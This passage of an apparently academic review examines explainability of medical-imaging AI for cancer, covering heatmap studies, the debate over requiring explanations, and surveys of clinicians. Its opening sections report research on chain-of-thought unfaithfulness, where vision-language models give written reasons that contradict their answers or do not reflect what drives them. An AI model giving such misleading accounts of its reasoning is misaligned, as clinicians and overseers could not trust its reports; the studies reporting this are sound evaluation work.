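Wang and colleagues also tested MedGemma's image-processing part without its language part. On four sets of skin images, it was about 10 percentage points more accurate on average than the full model. The full model therefore had useful visual information that it failed to use in its answers.

Results for mammograms were similar. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) asked four models for a BI-RADS category, a confidence score and a one-sentence reason. The reason usually agreed with the category, but both were wrong in 56% to 92% of the screening examinations with a usable reason, depending on the model. None of the models did better than always choosing the most common category. Their confidence also did not fall when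 the researchers changed the image, for instance by replacing the mammogram with an unrelated photograph. These were small open models, and larger commercial ones may do better.

A model could also give the correct category with a reason that contradicted it. One model correctly rated a mammogram BI-RADS 0, which means that the woman needs more imaging, but its reason was that the breast looked normal, which would be BI-RADS 1. A radiologist who read the reason would notice the contradiction, but a hospital that only counted correct categories would miss it.

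Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by editing that reasoning. Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, took reasoning that two models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, had written about medical images, changed one clinical detail, such as "present" to "absent", and had each model continue from the altered text as if it were its own. The answer changed to match the edit in 73.5% of eligible cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma, so the text influenced most answers but not all. Edits that swapped left and right had the least effect, which is a concern for biopsy planning.

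These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. LLaVA-Med's answer followed the same edited text in only 33.3% of cases when the researchers presented that text as outside evidence. A model whose answer follows its text may still make too little use of the image. Both models relied on the text even more when the researchers replaced the image with a plain grey square.

No test of written reasoning has become standard, because nobody has a record of the model's true reasons to compare with. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) makes this point about language models in general. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) checked one automatic test against human judgements of reasoning in non-medical text. The test did worse than guessing, scoring 0.35 where guessing would score 0.5. It rated genuine,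 correct reasoning as the least faithful, probably because a model that has really solved a problem can reach the answer again after someone deletes a step. Li and Su's tissue slides pose the same difficulty for deletion tests.

Another approach is to train models on better examples. *S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) assembled 12,000 medical images in which experts had linked each step of the reasoning to a marked area. Models trained on these images wrote text that better matched what the images contained. A clinician can check and refute a sentence more easily when it is tied to a box on the image.

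### Wrong flags and missed cancers

A hospital might accept an imperfect heatmap if it helped staff spot wrong flags. A map that highlighted the patient's shoulder or a label in the corner would be an obvious warning. Chapagai and colleagues tested this idea on 25,554 chest X-rays from the US and Vietnam. About half to two thirds of their models' flags were wrong, which gave them many errors to test.

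They measured how well the map's concentration on the chest separated correct flags from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the convolutional network, concentration scored 0.48 at the hospital where they had trained the model, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Vietnam. The model's confidence, measured as the distance of its score from the threshold, scored higher at all three, from 0.61 to 0.69. In Vietnam, keeping only the most confident half of the flags reduced the share of false ones from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50%.

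Adding the heatmap measure to the confidence score made almost no difference to error detection at best, and made it slightly worse at the hospital in Vietnam. This happened because the rule for using the measure was learned at the training hospital, where flags with more concentrated heatmaps were wrong slightly more often, while in Vietnam such flags were wrong less often.

This is strong evidence against using heatmaps as an automatic alarm. It is weaker evidence against radiologists using them, because a radiologist can notice much more than whether a map falls inside the chest, and might see that the hot spot lies on a rib or an old scar. Only one of the study's 12 findings, a lung mass or nodule, is a typical sign of cancer.

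Missed cancers are even harder to explain. Many products show a heatmap only when the score reaches a threshold, which is 10% for Lunit's mammography tool. If a cancer scores 4%, the radiologist sees an unmarked image and has no explanation to question. The software could still calculate a map for it. Chapagai and colleagues did this for findings that their convolutional network had missed, and the maps were more concentrated on the chest than those for X-rays where the finding was absent. Many were near misses, in which the model had detected some evidence of the finding but not enough to flag it.

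The confidence score mostly contained that information, because a near miss has a score just below the threshold. The maps slightly improved detection of missed findings at the two outside hospitals, but only after the researchers had recalibrated the method using correct diagnoses from each one. Showing a map for every low score would also cover thousands of normal mammograms with coloured patches, and a cancer that barely raised the score might have no hot spot near it.

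## The arguments for and against requiring explanations

People disagree about whether a hospital should refuse an accurate tool that lacks an explanation, though few object to explanations that are true and useful. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers on the question in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* and found no consensus or trend towards one. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, for example, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) respond to experts who doubt that explanation methods are reliable enough to appear in guidelines and standards.

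### Answering for a decision

A radiologist who dismisses an AI flag and misses a cancer is held responsible for the missed cancer. Some therefore argue that the radiologist must be able to examine the grounds for the flag. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) makes a modest version of this demand, that physicians should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output so that they can evaluate it. It also concedes that the available methods all seem somewhat unsatisfactory.

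The demand for explanations is most pressing when the radiologist and the software disagree. If a colleague at a consensus meeting calls a shadow suspicious, the radiologist can ask why. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* (2020) points out that the human brain is a black box too, since people easily rationalise their decisions afterwards, but others can at least probe a person's decision in conversation, which they can't do with a score of 10. One author quoted by Blackman and Veerapen thinks a doctor contradicted by a black box may be in a "rationally irresolvable situation". Another fears that doctors will follow the machine to avoid blame.

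Supporters of requiring explanations also appeal to the patient's right to informed consent. *Ethical-legal implications of AI-powered healthcare in critical perspective* (2025) adds "explicability" to the four traditional principles of medical ethics, meaning that someone can say how a system works and who is responsible for how it works. Opponents reply that consent has only ever required an account of risks and benefits, and that doctors often can't explain the mechanism anyway. Blackman and Veerapen cite estimates that up to two in three patients have some symptom for which they never get a medical explanation.

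Opponents of requiring explanations mainly reply that the case for them confuses using AI with obeying it. Clinicians can weigh an AI recommendation against the image, the patient's history and the physical examination. They already treat clinical guidelines this way, although about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. Blackman and Veerapen add that clinicians with other knowledge to draw on can judge AI treatment advice without an explanation, while those with none couldn't judge the explanation either.

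The dilemma leaves out the common case of a radiologist who knows enough to check a reason but has not thought of it. For example, a radiologist may recognise a faint distortion only once something points it out. But the general reply is strong in cancer imaging, because the radiologist can look at the same image as the software and find grounds for a decision there. If the marked spot has an irregular border, that border justifies a recall, even if the software reacted to something else.

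This reply works less well when there is nothing to look at. A two-year risk score may not correspond to any visible lesion, and a score that determines whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram takes effect before anyone has seen the image. *"Just" accuracy?* (2022) argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI allocates scarce medical resources, and radiologists' time is surely one of these. Blackman and Veerapen accept that fairness rules out black boxes that act autonomously, and their defence of other black boxes depends on having a human in the loop. In a programme that uses scores to assign readers, a radiologist still reads every mammogram, but the software alone determines whether a second one does.

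### Validation in place of explanation

The opposing view is that evidence of good results should matter more than explanations. Its best-known defender is the philosopher Alex John London, whom Blackman and Veerapen quote at length. London argues that medicine understands the causes of disease poorly, so tested results are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them. For years, surgeons preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. On London's view, a hospital that chose a less accurate tool because its recommendations came with explanations would be accepting avoidable harm to patients.

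Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion through different reasoning in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or less bias in decisions about individual patients, and they recommend rigorous validation instead. However, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

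*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which Ghassemi co-wrote, goes further and calls for the field to change direction. In one of its examples, a radiologist has found a lesion on a mammogram and is deciding whether to biopsy it. A good heatmap highlights the lesion the radiologist has already found but doesn't help with the biopsy decision. The paper proposes shifting effort from explanations to standard tests, expert review panels, certification and audit trails. Patients would then rely on the AI through professionals they already trust, much as they take a prescription without understanding the pharmacology.

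They also argue that explaining a black box is self-defeating, because a model that can be explained completely was never a black box, and any mismatch between the model and a partial explanation needs its own explanation, and so on forever. This argument is less convincing than the biopsy example. Blackman and Veerapen quote the reply that the ideal gas law simplifies the behaviour of gases but still explains it. A radiologist could find a partial explanation with a known error rate useful without a second explanation of the errors.

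"Verification" also covers two activities here. Experts can certify a tool before a hospital uses it, which requires statistics on many patients, or check each output before acting on it, as a consensus meeting does with a flag. Checking a flag means finding a reason to believe or doubt it, which again raises the question of whether an explanation would help.

Validation can miss dangerous errors like the one in a pneumonia model that both sides discuss. The model treated asthma as protective because hospitals had given patients with asthma aggressive intensive care, and more of them had survived. London replies that nobody should expect such a model to predict what would happen without that care. That is fair, but the model would have passed a test against past records, because those records also reflected the intensive care. A doctor who could see that asthma lowered the predicted risk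 would have spotted the danger before the hospital sent anyone with asthma home.

### The drug analogy

Doctors prescribe acetaminophen (paracetamol) although nobody fully understands how it works. Afroogh and colleagues, and several authors in Blackman and Veerapen's review, ask why AI should face a stricter standard.

One answer to the comparison between AI and painkillers is that a radiologist can sometimes see that a particular AI flag is wrong, for instance because the mark sits on an old surgical scar. A doctor usually can't tell in advance which patients a painkiller will fail, because trials establish the drug's average effect and, apart from known risks such as liver disease, the doctor has little else to go on.

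The earlier illustration of 10,000 women shows how much this can matter. The tool flagged 197 women, of whom 48 had cancer. Someone who knew only that 24% of flagged women had cancer would have to recall all 197 or none. If a radiologist instead looks at each flagged image and dismisses 100 of the 149 false alarms, along with two of the cancers, the hospital recalls 95 women, of whom 46 have cancer. The positive predictive value doubles from 24% to 48%, but two cancers are missed.

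A radiologist's ability to tell an AI system's false alarms from cancers doesn't show that anyone needs an explanation, because the radiologist may have used only the image and the system's mark. An explanation is worth adding only if it helps the radiologist dismiss more of the false alarms or fewer of the cancers.

Drugs also perform more consistently across hospitals than AI models do. A tablet contains the same compound everywhere, but one critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen notes that an AI model can perform much worse in another hospital in the same city. The critic cites a tool for diabetic eye disease that beat specialists during development but could not grade many of the images it received from a poorly lit hospital in Thailand. Blackman and Veerapen answer that hospitals can check for such problems by asking how the developer trained and tested the tool, and that a sensible-looking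 explanation can accompany a wrong answer. Both points are right, but they mean that a hospital can't rely on one good trial as a pharmacist can, and has to keep validating the tool locally.

The analogy works best for the decision to adopt a tool. A trial can measure how well radiologists perform with the software, including every flag they wrongly accept or dismiss. If they find more cancers with it, without too many extra recalls, a hospital has good reason to use it, even if nobody understands why the software flags what it does. The trial's average result is much less useful for deciding whether to believe the flag on one woman's mammogram.

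### Models that are interpretable by design

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shares the critics' distrust of explanations added afterwards but proposes instead building models that people can understand directly. An explanation that matched a model perfectly could replace it, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, a radiologist cannot tell whether the current patient is in the other 10%. Babic and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, also caution against requiring explanations of this kind. They call the result "ersatz understanding" (quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*), meaning that people feel they understand the model better when they don't.

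Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a dog, for which the heatmap of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the heatmap of evidence for "flute". A radiologist could face the same difficulty if the maps for "benign" and "malignant" both highlighted the lump.

The usual objection is that interpretable models are less accurate. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, at least as a general rule. Many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and a large enough collection of them probably includes one that people can understand. Blackman and Veerapen respond with a point about sets. Interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them can at most equal the best overall:

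best accuracy among interpretable models ≤ best accuracy among all models

The two arguments are compatible. The inequality shows that if developers find the best model of each kind, the interpretable one can't be more accurate than the unrestricted one, while Rudin's argument suggests that the difference in accuracy is often close to zero. Neither argument establishes how large the difference is for mammograms, and small differences matter in screening. If 60 in every 10,000 women have cancer, losing one percentage point of sensitivity means missing 60 more cancers per million women screened.

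Rudin's strongest evidence comes from data in tables, such as credit records and criminal histories. The main imaging example is a prototype network that identifies bird species about as accurately as the black-box model it was built from. This result is encouraging, but the faint signs of an early cancer are harder to name than parts of a bird, such as its throat.

Rudin considers two rules. The stronger would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes uses whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require sellers to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule looks more practical for hospitals, since a buyer could see how much accuracy the black box adds and decide whether that justifies using it.

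### Different accounts for different staff

These arguments are mostly about explanations for doctors. *The crucial role of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) also considers administrators and patients, and argues that performance figures alone can't ensure that a system is fair and reliable. Afroogh and colleagues also reject giving everyone the same explanation. They note that a pathologist needs an explanation based on tissue features and standard tumour classifications, which a Grad-CAM map doesn't supply.

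A manager setting the threshold for a flag has other questions: how many extra cases will go to consensus for each extra cancer found, whether the tool works worse for some women, and whether it has changed since the last software update. The manager can't answer any of these from a heatmap of one woman's breast.

Blackman and Veerapen think the worry about audiences is overstated, because the audience for an explanation is the clinician, who can put it into plainer words for the patient, as clinicians already do with laboratory results. That seems right for patients, but it doesn't help the manager, who can't work out a false alarm rate from explanations of individual recommendations. The manager mostly needs validation data, broken down by patient group and by scanner.

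Explanations help a manager when those figures go wrong and somebody has to find out why. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of X-ray machine rather than the patient's illness. Rudin says that even an explanation added afterwards would have exposed this. Rudin and Ghassemi therefore agree that such explanations can at least help specialists find faults in a model.

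### Four claims that evidence can test

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much a patient's understanding matters if it doesn't change the outcome. But much of it depends on four factual claims:

| Claim | Who depends on it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations are faithful. | Those who want clinicians to examine the software's own grounds | Altering what the explanation highlights barely changes the output. |
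| Explanations help clinicians catch errors. | Those who would require explanations for safety | Readers with explanations overrule no more wrong advice than readers with only a score and a mark. |
| Explanations raise warranted acceptance. | Those who expect explanations to build justified trust | Readers accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice. |
| Validation suffices without explanations. | Those who would rely on trials and monitoring | Validated tools cause harm that an explanation would have prevented. |

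Whether an explanation is faithful to the model is a separate question from whether it helps a clinician. A faithful heatmap may be useless to a radiologist who has already seen the lesion, and an unfaithful one may help by luck if it draws attention to the right spot. The technical tests described earlier mainly assess faithfulness.

Radiologists should accept advice when it is right, so a study has to measure how often they accept right and wrong advice separately. Suppose they accept 70% of correct flags and 20% of false ones, and that adding an explanation raises these figures to 85% and 35%. The gap is still 50 percentage points, so the radiologists trust the flags more but are no better at telling correct ones from false ones. With the 48 correct and 149 false flags in the illustration, they would accept about 7 more correct flags and 22 more false ones. A study that reported only the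 rise in acceptance would make the explanation look successful.

Researchers could test whether validation is enough by giving two groups of radiologists the same validated tool, adding explanations for one group, and comparing missed cancers and unnecessary recalls. Finding no difference would support the case for validation alone, provided the study was large enough to include rare failures like the one in the pneumonia model.

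## Interviews and surveys of doctors, radiographers and nurses

What clinicians want to know about AI depends heavily on their work. Doctors who use a predicted risk to choose treatments mostly ask about the patients the prediction is based on. Those who read images tend to worry less about how the software works, because they can look at the same image themselves.

For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Two of the clinicians were oncologists and only one was a radiologist. Five of the clinicians had used prediction models, for which there is often no image to check. Most participants wanted to compare the current patient with the patients whose data trained the model. One clinician asked whether a model trained on patients with limited spread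 to the lymph nodes (stage N1) would suit a patient with more extensive spread (N2).

For *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, Khumalo and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 18 professionals in cancer care and one medical AI developer. Most were using, introducing or evaluating AI tools, for example to read mammograms or to outline organs before radiotherapy. They disagreed about whether they needed explanations, but did not see the lack of them as a significant obstacle in image-based diagnosis. One did not want to know how the AI had calculated its result and would instead ask, "Is it really so suspicious?" Some wanted explanations from prediction tools, because knowing why a patient is at high risk can help a doctor decide what to do.

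This fits the argument that a radiologist can find grounds for a decision in the image itself. But the radiologist has to examine the image, and a few of the same participants had seen colleagues fail to do so. One described reviewers who "just buy the AI's decision" once it has pointed to something.

### Why a survey of physicians seems to disagree

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 people, whom they describe as physicians although 15% were medical students. 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis, including 64% who strongly agreed. Participants rated several ways of explaining a diagnosis on a chest X-ray, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The examples covered lung problems such as a collapsed lung, not cancer.

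| Explanation | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Box around the finding | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Chatbot | 3.67 | 2.76 | 2.73 | 2.76 |
| Box and written report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

A box with a written report came first on every measure. The heatmap scored worse than no explanation at all on everything except completeness.

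These results conflict with the cancer-care interviews less than they seem to. Wagner and Schlippe counted a box around the suspicious area as an explanation, but many mammography tools already mark that area. Some of the image readers who told Khumalo and Alaqra that they could manage without explanations may therefore already have been seeing half of the winning combination.

The participants also differed. Only 12% of survey participants, or about four people, worked in radiology, and 63% disagreed that they had experience with AI-based diagnosis. Psychiatrists and surgeons can't check a chest X-ray as well as radiologists can, so they need more help from the display. The questions differed too, and a radiologist who considers explanations important may still be willing to use a good tool that lacks them.

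Specialist image readers want explanations when offered them. For *Engaging with artificial intelligence in Mammography Screening*, Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2024) surveyed members of the Swedish Society of Breast Imaging in late 2021 and asked which kinds of information would help the radiologists judge how far to trust an AI assessment.

| Information | Would help to a high or somewhat high degree |
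|---|---|
| How the system goes on learning after installation | 83.0% |
| Which data trained it | 76.6% |
| How people labelled the training data | 74.5% |
| What in the image caused the score | 74.5% |
| Which professions took part in developing it | 68.1% |
| What would have to differ in the image to change the score | 59.6% |
| The underlying code or algorithms | 36.2% |

The ranking is more informative than the percentages, because the radiologists could say yes without having to give up reading time or accept a less accurate tool in exchange. Even the code, which few radiologists could use, appealed to more than a third of them.

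Of the society's 105 members, 47 replied, and 35 of those wanted to know what in the image had caused the score. The share among all members could be anywhere from 33%, if none of the other 58 wanted this, to 89%, if all of them did. Interviews have a similar problem, since people who volunteer to talk about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. Of the 26 clinicians Mingels invited, 18 declined or didn't take part, eight of them for lack of time.

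The main weakness is that people can't reliably report what they would do with an explanation, and a larger sample would not fix this. Wagner and Schlippe also showed their participants one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each type of explanation, and half of the participants trusted the incorrect ones. Even with the favourite combination of box and report, 32% of the participants' diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. The survey shows that a popular explanation can accompany many wrong diagnoses, but it can't show which explanation was safest, because each came with different X-rays and some may have been harder.

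### What staff want to know before they first use a tool

Clinicians in several of these studies wanted to know whom a tool was for, how well it worked and where it failed. Mingels gives an example of a tool used for a purpose it wasn't designed for. The Dutch tool INFLUENCE estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in women who have finished treatment intended to cure them. Researchers applied it to decisions about the first treatment, and its recommendations were inadequate.

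Developers usually report accuracy as the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. One of the Dutch clinicians objected that a model with an AUC of 0.88 can still be poor if it balances sensitivity and specificity badly for the question at hand. The objection is sound, because the AUC summarises performance across all possible thresholds and a hospital uses only one. Participants suggested reporting false positives and false negatives instead, as in the earlier example of 10,000 women.

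Mingels showed all participants three documents describing the same model. The Model Card, a short technical summary that developers write mainly for each other, was the least popular. Participants liked the first page of Model Facts best. It is based on the fact boxes that describe a drug's benefits and risks, but it left out how many patients were in the training data and who had been excluded. The third document, based on a checklist for research papers called TRIPOD-AI, included these details but was long. Most clinicians wanted a short summary inside the software, with more detail available on request. All participants saw the documents in the same order, which may have affected their preferences. The model was also not an imaging tool.

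Warnings caused more disagreement. The AI experts thought it would be safest for the software to block its use on patients outside its intended group, or at least to show a pop-up. Some clinicians wanted to decide for themselves whether to use it. One pointed out that some people in their sixties function like people over 70, so a strict age limit would exclude the wrong patients. Others expected busy colleagues to close pop-ups without reading them.

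Many clinicians would rather see a tool work than read about it. Several of the Swedish breast radiologists commented that they needed to test it on their own images first. For *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, Nilsen, Svedberg and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven radiologists, four radiographers and a physician assistant who worked with a commercial tool called AI-Doc at one Swedish hospital. The staff's examples mostly concerned blood clots in the lungs, not cancer. Before the tool went live, the department tried it on somewhere between a hundred and a thousand of its own past cases. After that, staff came to trust it by working alongside it, and one radiologist said that "if it matches, you gain trust".

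The researchers concluded that the "black box" problem seemed relatively unimportant to these staff. They inferred this partly from how much the staff trusted the tool, and the volunteers may have been its keenest users. Still, the conclusion agrees with what Khumalo and Alaqra heard from image readers in cancer care.

Whether a tool matches the radiologist's own judgment is a weak test in cancer screening, however, because almost every mammogram is normal. About three quarters of the Swedish breast radiologists read more than roughly 5,000 screening examinations a year. At the cancer rate in the earlier illustration, 5,000 examinations would include 30 cancers. A tool with 80% sensitivity would miss six of them, and a tool with 50% sensitivity would miss 15. The worse tool would miss only nine more cancers in a year, and the radiologist would notice only the misses that she caught herself.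 Both tools would therefore seem to match her judgment nearly all the time.

A formal test on past cases with known outcomes is better, as long as it includes enough cancers, but it can still mislead. One of Khumalo and Alaqra's participants described a commercial product that passed the hospital's own validation and then produced too many false positives in use. Staff therefore also need to know who monitors the tool after installation and whom to tell if it seems to be getting worse.

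### What they want while reading an image

Allen, Yawson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, review CheXplain, a project whose developers asked radiologists and referring doctors what a chest X-ray tool should show them. Both groups wanted probabilities and reasons based on medical knowledge. The referring doctors also expected the tool to mark on the image where it had found something. Doctors tried to understand the AI's results only when relevant to a diagnosis they were already considering, so the developers recommended letting each user choose how much explanation to see.

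Breast radiologists routinely compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, because a small density that was not there two years ago is more worrying than one that has looked the same for a decade. Some of the Swedish respondents commented that an AI system would have to do this too before they could trust it in screening. Users need to know if a tool uses only the current examination, because that could explain a high score on an old, unchanged scar. They also need to know that a low score from such a tool doesn't mean the software has compared the mammogram with earlier ones.

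Confidence in AI may also need to vary with the type of case. One Swedish radiologist would trust AI to a somewhat high degree on easy cases, but only to a somewhat low degree when the breast tissue was harder to assess. Separate accuracy figures for dense and non-dense breasts would help this radiologist more than a single figure for all women.

Allegretto's *Breast radiologists interested in using AI, but with a catch* reports on a study led by Nathaniel Hendrix of Harvard, in which breast radiologists preferred to see the AI's marks after finishing their own review. The English chest-imaging programme described earlier required this order. Reviewing the images first gives clinicians an independent opinion to compare with the AI's, which no explanation can supply once they have seen its output.

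### Radiologists, pathologists, dermatologists and oncologists

Few studies compare specialties directly, so evidence of how they differ has to come from separate, mostly small projects. Radiologists are the best studied. In the Swedish survey, they asked mainly about the score, the training data and how the system would change over time.

Pathologists work with much larger images, and a suspicious area may occupy a tiny part of the slide. They also have to justify both a grade and a diagnosis. Allen and colleagues describe PathNarratives, a project on bowel cancer slides whose developers studied pathologists' report templates and watched two pathologists at work. The developers then built a system for labelling slides that linked each marked area to its features and to the reasoning behind the diagnosis. These detailed explanations increased pathologists' trust and confidence in the AI,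 but the increase does not show whether that confidence was deserved.

Pathologists also have reason to ask where a model's slides came from. One of Khumalo and Alaqra's participants said that claims about pathology models had been "highly exaggerated", and that the models worked well on one group of patients but "behave in a crazy way" on slides from elsewhere. A clear explanation of the tissue features would not fix that problem. Drogt, Milota and colleagues (2024) interviewed radiologists and pathologists for *The Promise of AI for Image-Driven Medicine*. They recommend "healthy skepticism" and ask whether AI is always the right answer to the problems these specialists face.

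There is little evidence on which explanations dermatologists prefer. Allen and colleagues found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer, but only eight looked at how people interact with the explanations. In one of these, two dermatologists compared five kinds of heatmap for melanoma and liked Grad-CAM and a variant of it best. They were choosing only between heatmaps and were not offered a description such as "atypical pigment network", which a concept-based system would give. Their preference therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with that of Wagner and Schlippe's participants, who disliked the heatmap.

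Oncologists often use AI later, when they are choosing a treatment. An oncologist who reads that a patient has a 30% risk of recurrence can't check that figure against an image. This probably explains much of the difference between the findings of Mingels, whose clinicians had mainly used prediction models, and those of Khumalo and Alaqra, whose participants often had images.

### When the clinician and the AI disagree

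*UK reporting radiographers' perceptions of AI in radiographic image interpretation* (Rainey, O'Regan and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 86 radiographers who write diagnostic reports on images. If the AI agreed with them, 57% said they would feel more certain of their diagnosis. If it disagreed, 34% said they would feel less certain and 70% said they would seek a second opinion.

Seeking a second opinion is sensible, and in a screening programme the consensus meeting already provides one. A radiographer reporting chest X-rays alone needs to know whom to ask and how quickly that person will answer. Extra certainty from agreeing with the AI is harder to justify if the radiographer saw its output first, because the two opinions are then not independent.

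Explanations can also disagree with each other, as the technical tests showed. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care about such disagreements. The study used a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate, and did not involve cancer or images. For each of two patients, the clinicians saw two lists of the three factors that had contributed most to the alert, each produced by a different explanation method.

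For the first patient, one list put the vital sign that had triggered the alarm first, and the other left it out. For the second patient, both lists included the right vital sign but ranked it differently. Most of the clinicians were not very concerned, as long as the alert was accurate. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was "not that great", and would then work out what was wrong with the patient. A few clinicians found it unsettling when a list included factors that seemed out of place. One senior doctor said that information out of context could be enough to make them less certain.

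Their tolerance makes sense in intensive care, where either list would lead them to go and examine the patient. It may not carry over to mammography. If one heatmap highlights the upper part of the breast and another the lower part, a radiologist who can't see a lesion in either place doesn't know where to look more closely. The study also can't show whether conflicting explanations would help clinicians notice a wrong alert, because every alert in it was correct.

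The intensive-care clinicians thought that junior staff would need explanations most and that everyone would need them less as they got used to a tool. This is plausible if the explanations are for learning, but junior staff may also be the least able to tell when a fluent explanation is wrong. One of Khumalo and Alaqra's participants had noticed that younger professionals were more easily influenced by AI results, and others wanted trainees to do some work without AI so that they would develop their own judgment.

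Most of the cancer-care professionals accepted that they would be responsible for the final decision and any error in it. They said much less about what to write down when they overrule the AI. A useful record would probably include the AI's output, whether the clinician saw it before or after forming an opinion, and the clinical reason for dismissing it, such as "scar from 2019 surgery, unchanged". Without the reason, someone later reviewing a missed cancer could not tell whether a clinician had considered the AI's flag or nobody had looked at it.

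### Radiographers

Radiographers use AI in at least two jobs. Some write diagnostic reports, as radiologists do, and need the same information about an AI flag. Others take the image and look after the patient, and for them a flag mainly changes what happens in the next hour.

Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, studied five hospitals that were testing AI triage of chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer. They conducted 34 interviews with hospital staff, many of them radiographers, before and after the tool arrived. On randomly chosen days, the software moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. A radiologist or reporting radiographer then reviewed them immediately, and the hospital could offer the patient a CT scan the same day.

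Staff mostly saw the tool as a second check and did not want it to report X-rays by itself, partly because it flagged too many normal findings. They found triage useful, but its usefulness depended on the local workload. A department that already reports X-rays within the hour gains little from reordering them. Where there is a backlog, radiographers need to know what it means when an X-ray moves up the queue, and that a patient whose X-ray did not move up has not received the all-clear.

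Fast triage also means that a patient may still be in the building when the result arrives. In the Swedish department that Nilsen and colleagues studied, a radiographer said that patients now stayed a little longer and received information before they left. The radiographer added that this led to more contact between radiographers and radiologists. In England, both staff and patients wanted AI to stay in a supporting role, particularly when someone had to deliver sensitive news.

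Many radiographers don't feel ready to explain AI decisions to others. Rainey and colleagues surveyed 86 radiographers in early 2021, when only nine of them were using AI in their reporting. Although 62% agreed that they understood how an AI system reaches its decisions, only 29% would be confident explaining those decisions to patients and carers, and 28% to other health professionals. Nobody strongly agreed with either statement about confidence. The gap suggests that "understanding" often meant a general idea of how AI works.

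According to AuntMinnie's *U.K. radiographers need boost to explain AI to patients*, 76 of the 86 respondents said an indication of overall performance would make an AI system more trustworthy, and 67 said a visual explanation would. Neither would be much use to a worried patient waiting for a CT scan, who is more likely to ask whether they have cancer than how a neural network works. The radiographer could truthfully say that software marked the X-ray for an early look, that a named professional has since checked it, and that the scan is to find out what the mark is. Hospitals could agree on this wording in advance, along with an answer for patients who ask how often such marks turn out to be cancer.

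Radiographers also need a way to raise a concern that the software has missed. If a patient mentions coughing up blood but the software hasn't flagged the X-ray, the radiographer should know whom to call and be free to do so regardless of the AI's result.

### Nurses

Researchers have rarely asked nurses about AI that detects cancer. The studies of cancer nurses mostly concern other uses of AI or nurses' general attitudes to it. In *Perception of AI Symptom Models in Oncology Nursing*, for example, Nicholson, Sloss and colleagues (2026) asked oncology nurses about models that predict which patients' symptoms will get worse during treatment. A survey called *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured oncology nurses' readiness for AI, their attitudes and their anxiety. Neither study shows how a hospital should explain cancer-detection AI to nurses in a breast assessment clinic.

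In *Assessing Nurses' Knowledge Regarding the Application of Artificial Intelligence Among Nursing Practice* (2025), a general survey of nurses in Saudi Arabia, most respondents agreed that they would follow the doctor's opinion if the doctor and the AI disagreed. That is usually reasonable, since a doctor can consider information the software doesn't have. But if a flag never reached the doctor, or the doctor dismissed it without looking, a nurse who always defers would not raise it.

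AI might also give nurses more weight in such disagreements. One doctor in the Australian study expected these tools to become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data more than someone's gut feeling. This could help a nurse whose concern the AI supports, but it could equally hurt one who has noticed something wrong with a patient the software rates as low risk.

The intensive-care nurses in that study could respond to an alert by examining the patient. Nurses in a cancer clinic usually can't check a flag on a mammogram or tissue slide this way. They probably need to know whether a radiologist or pathologist has reviewed the flag, what that specialist decided, and whom to contact if the patient's symptoms don't fit the decision. These needs are inferred from the nurses' job, not from survey data. Researchers could test them fairly easily by recording what patients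 ask nurses at assessment appointments and which questions the nurses can't answer.

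## Studies of how hospitals choose, approve and monitor AI tools

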